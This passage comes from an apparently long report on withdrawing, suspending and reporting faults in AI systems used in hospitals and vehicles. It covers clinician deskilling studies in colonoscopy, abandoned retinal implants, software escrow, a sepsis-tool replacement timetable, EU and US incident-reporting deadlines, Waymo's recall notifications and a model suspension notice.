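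The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* requires agencies to keep compliance records and to wipe the servers. The team should therefore test its archive before it wipes anything.

### Whether people can still do the work unaided

A manual fallback depends on people who may not have worked without the system for years. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference, as reported by Tanner (2026) in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* In a US survey, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

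The best evidence on actual performance comes from colonoscopy, where some software marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. Hospitals already track the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the change with those from about three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

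| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Whether AI caused the decline is much less certain. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients may therefore have differed too,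 and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest declines, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The last row of the table adds to the doubt. If the doctors had lost only their ability to work without AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they did before it was introduced. Instead, their rate with AI was three points lower, although that difference may be due to chance. Heavier workloads or lower-risk patients would reduce the rates both with and without AI, but so would doctors becoming less careful in general. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

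Later studies are more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one Japanese centre and found no decline in unaided detection over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that developers of the software were on the research team. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, withdrawing it could help some patients.

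Unlike these two studies, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers a complete removal of AI from doctors' work. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

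| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. They suggest that the Polish decline may fade once AI is gone. But their margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and they did not count smaller polyps. Each doctor had also used AI for only 69 to 312 colonoscopies, so the trial cannot show what would happen after ten years of use, or to doctors who had trained with AI from the start.

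Trainees are probably the greatest concern. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a US study of 334,000 colonoscopies, in which adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the software and fell slightly at the others. An editorial accompanying the study warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is withdrawn. The study did not measure unaided skill, but its results suggest that withdrawing the software could lower detection by several percentage points even if nobody's skill had declined.

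Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, is less worried. He told the same conference as Poon that he had once feared younger surgeons would not know how to open an abdomen when keyhole surgery went wrong. Better technology later made many of those operations unnecessary. This is a good argument against preserving every old skill, but it assumes that the newer technology remains available, which a hospital planning to withdraw a system cannot assume.

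Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled practice with AI switched off and separate audits of work with and without it. An audit would need about 330 unaided colonoscopies to detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the earlier sample-size formula. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in three months, so one doctor would need about two and a half years. A department can combine its doctors' results, but it may then overlook a doctor whose skill has declined badly.

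### When the provider disappears

A hospital can replace software if its supplier fails, but a patient cannot replace an implant as easily. Second Sight's Argus II retinal implant gave blind people a crude form of vision. More than 350 people had received it, and the company began to phase it out in 2019, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. The Argus II did not use machine learning, but the same problem could arise with an implant that does.

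Ross Doerr, one of the patients, said Second Sight contacted none of them after its financial difficulties in 2020, according to Patient Safety Learning. He told Science Friday that the "lifetime support" he had been promised turned out to mean the life of the company. Another patient, Barbara Campbell, was about to go down the stairs in a New York subway station when her implant beeped and shut down. Pixel Envy's *Second Sight’s Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* quotes her account from an IEEE Spectrum investigation.

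These patients had no good options. They could keep using a device that a single broken wire might permanently disable, or leave a failed one in the eye. Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business, leaving patients "in the dark"* (2022) notes that a defunct implant can cause medical complications or interfere with MRI scans, and that removing it can be painful or expensive.

An AI-enabled device can fail in several ways after its provider is gone. If its model runs on the provider's servers, the device stops working when nobody pays for the servers. If it depends on a phone app, a phone update may disable it. Even if it keeps running, nobody checks it for drift. Designers can reduce the harm by giving the device a simpler mode that needs no outside service. An insulin pump, for example, can be designed to deliver insulin at a fixed rate without its algorithm.

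In **source-code escrow**, an independent party holds a copy of the software and releases it if the provider fails. For a machine-learning system, the deposit must also include the trained model, the code that prepares its inputs, the test data and the digital keys that let a device accept an update. Patients and hospitals still need engineers who can use these materials and a company willing to take legal responsibility for the product. A deposit is much more credible if an outside engineer has rebuilt the working product from it.

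**Guaranteed support periods** help when a solvent company decides to stop supporting a product, because customers can enforce the contract. They offer little protection if the company goes bankrupt. For an implant, the period should start from each patient's operation, or the last patients to receive the device will have the shortest support.

Suppose a company sets aside money for ten years of patient support in case it fails. At $4,000 per patient a year, supporting 350 patients would cost $14 million, or $40,000 per device. An independent trustee has to hold the money, because creditors could otherwise claim it. Setting this money aside would raise the device's price and might keep a small company's device off the market. A fund shared by many companies would cost each of them less, since few are likely to fail at once.

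Implants should have both code in escrow and a protected fund, because nobody will maintain the code unpaid, and a fund without the code can pay for little more than removal. For hospital software outside the body, a fallback that staff have practised and readable records are usually enough, and they cost much less.

### A timetable for a hospital warning tool

Suppose a provider will end support for a hospital's sepsis tool on 30 September 2027. The hospital has 300 inpatients and about two new sepsis cases a day, and it has chosen a replacement. Each step in the table starts only if the hospital passes the test beside it. The pass marks are illustrative.

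| Date in 2027 | Next step | Go only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Map everything that uses the tool | The provider has confirmed the end date in writing |
| 5 April | Nurses check every patient by hand for 24 hours | Every use of the tool has an owner and a substitute |
| 3 May | Run the replacement silently beside the old tool | Nurses completed 95% of the manual checks on time on every ward |
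| 21 June | Switch the first wards to the replacement | It missed no more than 8 of 70 sepsis cases |
| 19 July | Switch the other wards | Staff on the first wards answered 95% of its alerts on time |
| 2 August | Block the old tool's outputs and links | Every ward has used the replacement for two weeks |
| 6 September | Archive the records and close user accounts | Nobody and nothing has requested an old score for 35 days |
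| 20 September | Wipe the old tool's storage | Someone outside the project has reproduced 20 past alerts from the archive |

During the manual trial in April, the old tool should keep running, with its alerts visible only to a senior nurse who can step in. This protects patients and shows which cases the ward nurses would have missed.

The silent comparison takes seven weeks because the hospital needs 35 days to see 70 cases and up to 14 more days to confirm them. A replacement that catches 80% of cases would pass the test about 4% of the time. One that catches 90% would fail about a quarter of the time, so a failure is a reason to collect more cases before rejecting the replacement. The 35-day wait in August is long enough to include a run of each monthly program.

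The schedule has room for one repeat of the comparison, which would end on 9 August. The hospital could still switch every ward and block the old tool's outputs by 20 September. The archiving and wiping could follow after support ends, since no patient would depend on the old tool by then. A second repeat would run until 27 September, which is too late. The hospital should therefore decide in March what it will do if the replacement is not ready. It could pay for extended support, if the provider offers it, or budget for 90 hours of manual checks a day, which is more than 11 eight-hour nursing shifts.

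## Telling users, the public and authorities

Stopping a faulty system protects people only if those who rely on it know it has stopped. A nurse who does not know that the sepsis tool is off may take the absence of alerts to mean that no patient is showing signs of sepsis. The alarm that signals a driver to take over within seconds is built into the car, but a notice that a system has stopped needs a sender, a list of recipients and a way to check that it arrived.

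### Three messages about one fault

A provider or deployer may have to send three different messages about the same fault. One letter rarely suits both staff and a regulator, because staff need an instruction they can follow at once and a regulator needs enough detail to judge the risk elsewhere.

| | Fault or restriction | Suspension or withdrawal | Report to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Each deployer's safety contact, staff who use the outputs, outsiders who can avoid the danger | The same people, plus the owner of any program that reads the outputs | The regulator for that product and place |
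| What it must contain | Affected versions and sites; what goes wrong and when; what to do meanwhile | When and why the system stops; the fallback; past outputs in doubt; any replacement and its start date | The event and the harm; the software version; the suspected link; action taken so far |
| How to confirm receipt | A named person replies, and the sender telephones anyone who does not | Each site confirms that its fallback is working | The sender files the regulator's dated acknowledgement |

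Suppose a provider emails 200 hospitals about a fault. If 80% of the addresses are current, 70% of those recipients open the email that day and 75% of those pass it to the right department, the warning reaches that department at only 84 hospitals. The provider should therefore count replies rather than emails sent. If it switches the tool off remotely, it can confirm from its logs that the tool has stopped, but not that nurses have begun their manual checks.

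The Digital Transformation Agency requires Australian government bodies planning to withdraw an AI system to tell employees, partners and users the schedule, the reasons and the expected effects. They must also provide support and information about alternatives. The requirement does not mention confirming that people received the notice, and a hospital should add that step.

### Field safety notices and recall letters

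The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to send users a *field safety notice* when it corrects a medical device already on the EU market to reduce a serious risk. The notice must identify the affected devices, explain the fault and its risks without understating them, and list everything users have to do. Except in urgent cases, the authority can comment on a draft first. In the US, the FDA's recall guidelines call for *effectiveness checks*, in which the company verifies that recipients got the notice and acted on it. Depending on the hazard, the company may check every recipient, a sample or none.

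US car makers must write to registered owners within 60 days of filing a recall report with NHTSA. The letter describes the defect, the danger, the free repair and any precautions to take before the repair. If no repair is available yet, owners get an interim letter, then a second one when it is.

Many people who are told about a fault do not act on it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that owners had brought in an average of about 65% of the passenger vehicles recalled from 2000 to 2008 for repair. At that rate, about 1,355 of the 3,871 Waymo cars in the freeway recall would have kept the fault, but Waymo could update all of them because it owned them.

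Letters to doctors can have even less effect. In 1998, US doctors received letters warning them not to give the heartburn drug cisapride to patients with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines, because it could cause fatal heart rhythms. Walter Smalley and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2000 that, after the warning, the share of cisapride users who should not have taken it fell from 26% to 24% at one of three sites, from 30% to 28% at another and from 60% to 58% at the third.

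Neither study measured how many people read the letters, and prescribing a drug differs from using software. But a provider of AI software can do better than a letter by putting the warning on the screen where staff see the output, or by blocking the faulty function. It can then use the letter to explain why.

### Reporting deadlines

| Rule | Event | Deadline | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
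| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident in general | 15 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it |
| | Death | 10 days | As above |
| | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | As above |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Serious incident in general | 15 days | The manufacturer becomes aware of it |
| | Death or unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days | As above |
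| | Serious threat to public health | 2 days | As above |
| US device reports: manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | 30 days | Any employee becomes aware of it |
| | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | 5 working days | A manager or safety specialist learns that action is necessary |
| US device reports: hospital | Death or serious injury | 10 working days | Medical staff become aware of it |
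| NHTSA crash order | Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days | The company receives notice of the crash |
| | Most other reportable crashes | 15th of the next month | As above |
| NHTSA recall report | Safety defect | 5 working days | The company determines that the defect exists |

These deadlines are outer limits. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report immediately once it has established a link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If it is still investigating at the deadline, it can send an incomplete report and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. These may include a recall or a ban on sales, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).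 A provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 73 covers only incidents that have led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It does not cover near misses, whereas the US device rules cover some.

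Article 73 of the EU AI Act also leaves out most of the AI in cars, aircraft and hospitals. Cars and aircraft fall under their own EU laws, and Article 73 is not among the few articles of the AI Act that apply to them. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so the manufacturer reports a death or injury under the Medical Device Regulation. Article 73 matters more for systems such as software that ranks emergency calls or controls a water supply. If one company makes both the call-ranking software and the general-purpose AI model it runs on, the company reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

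The Article 73 duty to report incidents formally began on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed three sections of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, *European Union*, accordingly treats incident reporting and Article 72 monitoring as in force since August for AI in regulated products.

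In practice, Article 73's reporting duty may have little effect until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed until then. Systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers that set up their reporting now will not have to rely on this interpretation of the dates.

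The Commission's guidance on Article 73 still appears to be a draft, although the law required it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft and a reporting form on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page. Later in November, a Commission proposal still listed the guidance as under preparation. Until it is final, providers have to work with a definition of "serious incident" that, according to DLA Piper (2025), industry has widely criticised because many of its terms are undefined or vague.

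### What starts the clock

Article 73 does not define when a company "becomes aware" of an incident. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls gives a low priority to a man who dies on 1 June, and the call centre first suspects the software on 4 June. If the clock starts with the call centre's suspicion, the report is due by 14 June. The provider then has nine days to report if the call centre tells it on 5 June, but only two if the call centre waits until 12 June. The draft guidance requires deployers, such as the call centre, to tell the provider within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

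The words "where applicable" could also mean that the deployer's awareness counts only when the deployer files the report. It is safer to plan for the earlier date and record when anyone first suspected the system.

Under US medical device rules, a manufacturer can become aware of a problem through trend analysis as well as from a single report. The five-day reporting deadline could therefore start running if a manager concludes from a drift chart that a fault behind a reportable event needs urgent action. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, which then has its own duty to report.

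The five-working-day deadline for reporting a vehicle recall starts later, when the company itself decides that a safety defect exists, so it does not shorten the time before that decision. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the school-bus recall 71 days after the first known event.

### Proving that an output caused harm

Suppose a sepsis tool normally misses 20% of cases, and a fault raises this to 40%. Of ten patients it misses during the fault, it would have missed about five anyway. Engineers can often identify the other five by running the saved inputs through a working version. But they cannot show that a nurse would have acted on an alert, or that earlier treatment would have saved the patient. If nurses act in time on 80% of alerts and earlier treatment saves a quarter of those patients, they can estimate that about one of the five died because of the fault, but they cannot identify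 that patient.

Reporting rules therefore require much less than proof that the system caused the harm. In the EU, a reasonable likelihood of a link is enough, and under the Commission's draft, the link can be indirect. Latham & Watkins give the example of an incorrect medical analysis that causes harm only after a clinician acts on it. US device makers must report if the device "may have caused or contributed to" the harm, and a report is not an admission that it did. Under NHTSA's crash order, a crash counts if the system was on in the previous 30 seconds, whether or not the system contributed to it.

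The crash order's approach is the easiest to apply, but it would not work well in a hospital. If a sepsis tool scores every patient, every patient's death would follow one of its outputs, and the hospital would have to report them all. A hospital could instead report a death when the tool's output was wrong and staff might reasonably have relied on it.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The provider can still switch the system off to contain the problem, save a copy of the exact version and its logs, and tell the authority before installing a repair.

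### The people Waymo did not have to notify

Waymo wrote in both its school-bus and freeway recall filings with NHTSA that there was "no need for notifications to owners, dealers or distributors" because it owned all the affected cars. The rule for recall letters is written for owners who decide how to use the car and are often inside it. A robotaxi's owner is a company that already knows about the fault, and the people at risk are passengers and everyone nearby.

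| Group | Risk described in the filings | What a warning would let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | The car may enter a freeway construction zone at speed | Choose a trip on surface streets |
| Schools | A car that has stopped for a bus may set off again too early | Tell bus drivers to watch stopped cars before letting students cross; save video |
| Road workers | Cars may drive between the cones into a closed lane | Post a lookout or block the gap with a truck |
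| Police | A car may drive past ramp-closure signs | Put a vehicle across the ramp; have Waymo's emergency number ready |

The police had another reason to want details. Waymo told NHTSA that its freeway repair also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles when they may be in a construction zone. Officers working in a construction zone before June could not have known from a recall letter that this response needed improvement.

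The filings do not show whether Waymo warned any of these groups voluntarily. Waymo's November 2025 letter to Austin's school district was too vague for bus drivers to act on.

The recall filings are public, but they came too late to serve as warnings. Waymo filed the school-bus report 23 days after repairing the last car, and the freeway report three days after. If Waymo had warned school districts on 30 October, when it decided on an urgent repair, they would have known about the fault during the 18 days when some cars still had it.

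A company has good reasons not to announce every fault. Schools and road crews that receive frequent warnings may stop reading them. Early information may be wrong, and a detailed description could help someone provoke the fault deliberately. A warning can also shift the work of staying safe from the company to a bus driver who is already busy. If the company can remove the danger within an hour, most warnings would arrive after it was gone.

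These objections are reasons to keep notices short and selective, but not to withhold them altogether. A company should warn a group if its members are still exposed and can usefully act on the warning. The school-bus fault clearly met this test, since each affected city has a limited number of school districts and the danger lasted for weeks. Road workers met it until Waymo restricted freeway driving, and state transport departments could have passed on the message. Passengers did not need a separate warning once the cars had stopped using freeways, but they would have needed one if Waymo had continued the service with a known fault. NHTSA could close much of the gap by requiring fleet owners to list in each recall filing which outside groups they warned, when and how.

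### Telling patients and reviewing past decisions

A patient may not know that an AI tool played a part in their care. In England, healthcare providers have a legal duty to tell a patient about an unexpected incident that appears to have caused at least moderate harm, to apologise and to follow up in writing. The duty applies whether the fault was in an AI tool or a pump. Disclosure is harder to judge when a patient received a doubtful output but has no known harm.

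Those who favour telling all of them argue that patients have a right to know about errors in their own care, and that some will have symptoms that make a second look urgent. Opponents argue that most of the letters would frighten people whose results were correct, and that replying to thousands of worried patients would take staff away from the few who need help.

Some hospitals also worry that disclosing errors will lead to lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system adopted a policy of disclosing errors and offering compensation where its care had been at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison hospital, and claims may have been falling elsewhere too, so it does not prove that openness reduced them. But it is evidence that disclosure need not cause a large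 rise in claims.

Whether to review past decisions depends on how long an output continues to affect care. A sepsis score is useful for only a few hours. Once a patient has gone home well, reviewing the score can help an investigation but not the patient. If an AI tool misses a cancer on a chest scan, a doctor may rely on that result for a year while the cancer grows, so a review can still change the outcome.

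Suppose a fault causes the chest-scan tool from the earlier examples to catch 80% of cancers instead of 90% for three weeks. In that time it processes 6,000 scans, which include about 60 cancers, and misses 12 of them instead of six. If radiologists notice half of the cancers that the tool misses, six patients have an undetected cancer, three of them because of the fault.

Rereading all of the roughly 5,520 unmarked scans at three minutes each would take 276 hours. The hospital can instead run the 6,000 scans through a working version of the tool and reread only those that it newly marks. If it newly marks 100 scans, rereading them takes five hours and should find about three of the six cancers. Even a working tool would miss the other three, so finding them requires the full reread. The hospital should do the short review at once and then decide whether the full reread is the best use of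 its radiologists' time.

The hospital should tell every patient whose result changes, explain that software contributed to the error and arrange treatment in the same conversation. It should also tell patients who were harmed, even if nothing more can be done for them. If even the short review will take more than a week or two, the hospital should write to everyone affected so that people with symptoms can come forward. If a check shows that the fault could not have altered a patient's care, a public statement is enough.

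Such decisions predate current AI. In 2016, the MHRA investigated errors in how SystmOne, a record system used by many English GPs, calculated patients' risk of heart attack and stroke. The regulator considered the risk to patients low and left GPs to contact those who needed further action. This avoided alarming people unnecessarily, but it depended on each practice having time to check its list.

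### A model suspension notice

A suspension notice should fit on one screen and start with what has stopped. It should give the period when the system's output may have been wrong, counted from the earliest time the fault could have started, because staff can shorten this period later more easily than they can extend it. The notice should not guess at the cause.

> **CHEST-SCAN TOOL SWITCHED OFF AT ALL SITES**  
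> **What has stopped:** The software that marks suspected cancers on chest scans. Scanners and image viewers are working normally.  
> **When it stopped:** Tuesday 23 March 2027, 10:40.  
> **Results in doubt:** All chest scans from 07:00 on 2 March to 10:40 on 23 March. The tool may have left cancers unmarked. Do not treat an unmarked scan as evidence that a patient is clear.  
> **What to do now:** Read all new chest scans without the tool. If a patient scanned in this period has worrying symptoms, request a second reading today. Radiology is reviewing the other scans and will contact patients whose results change.  
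> **Who to call:** Duty radiologist, extension 4417, day or night.  
> **Next update:** Today at 16:00, even if there is no news.  
> **Confirm receipt:** The senior person on each shift must reply by 11:30. Radiology will phone any department that has not replied.
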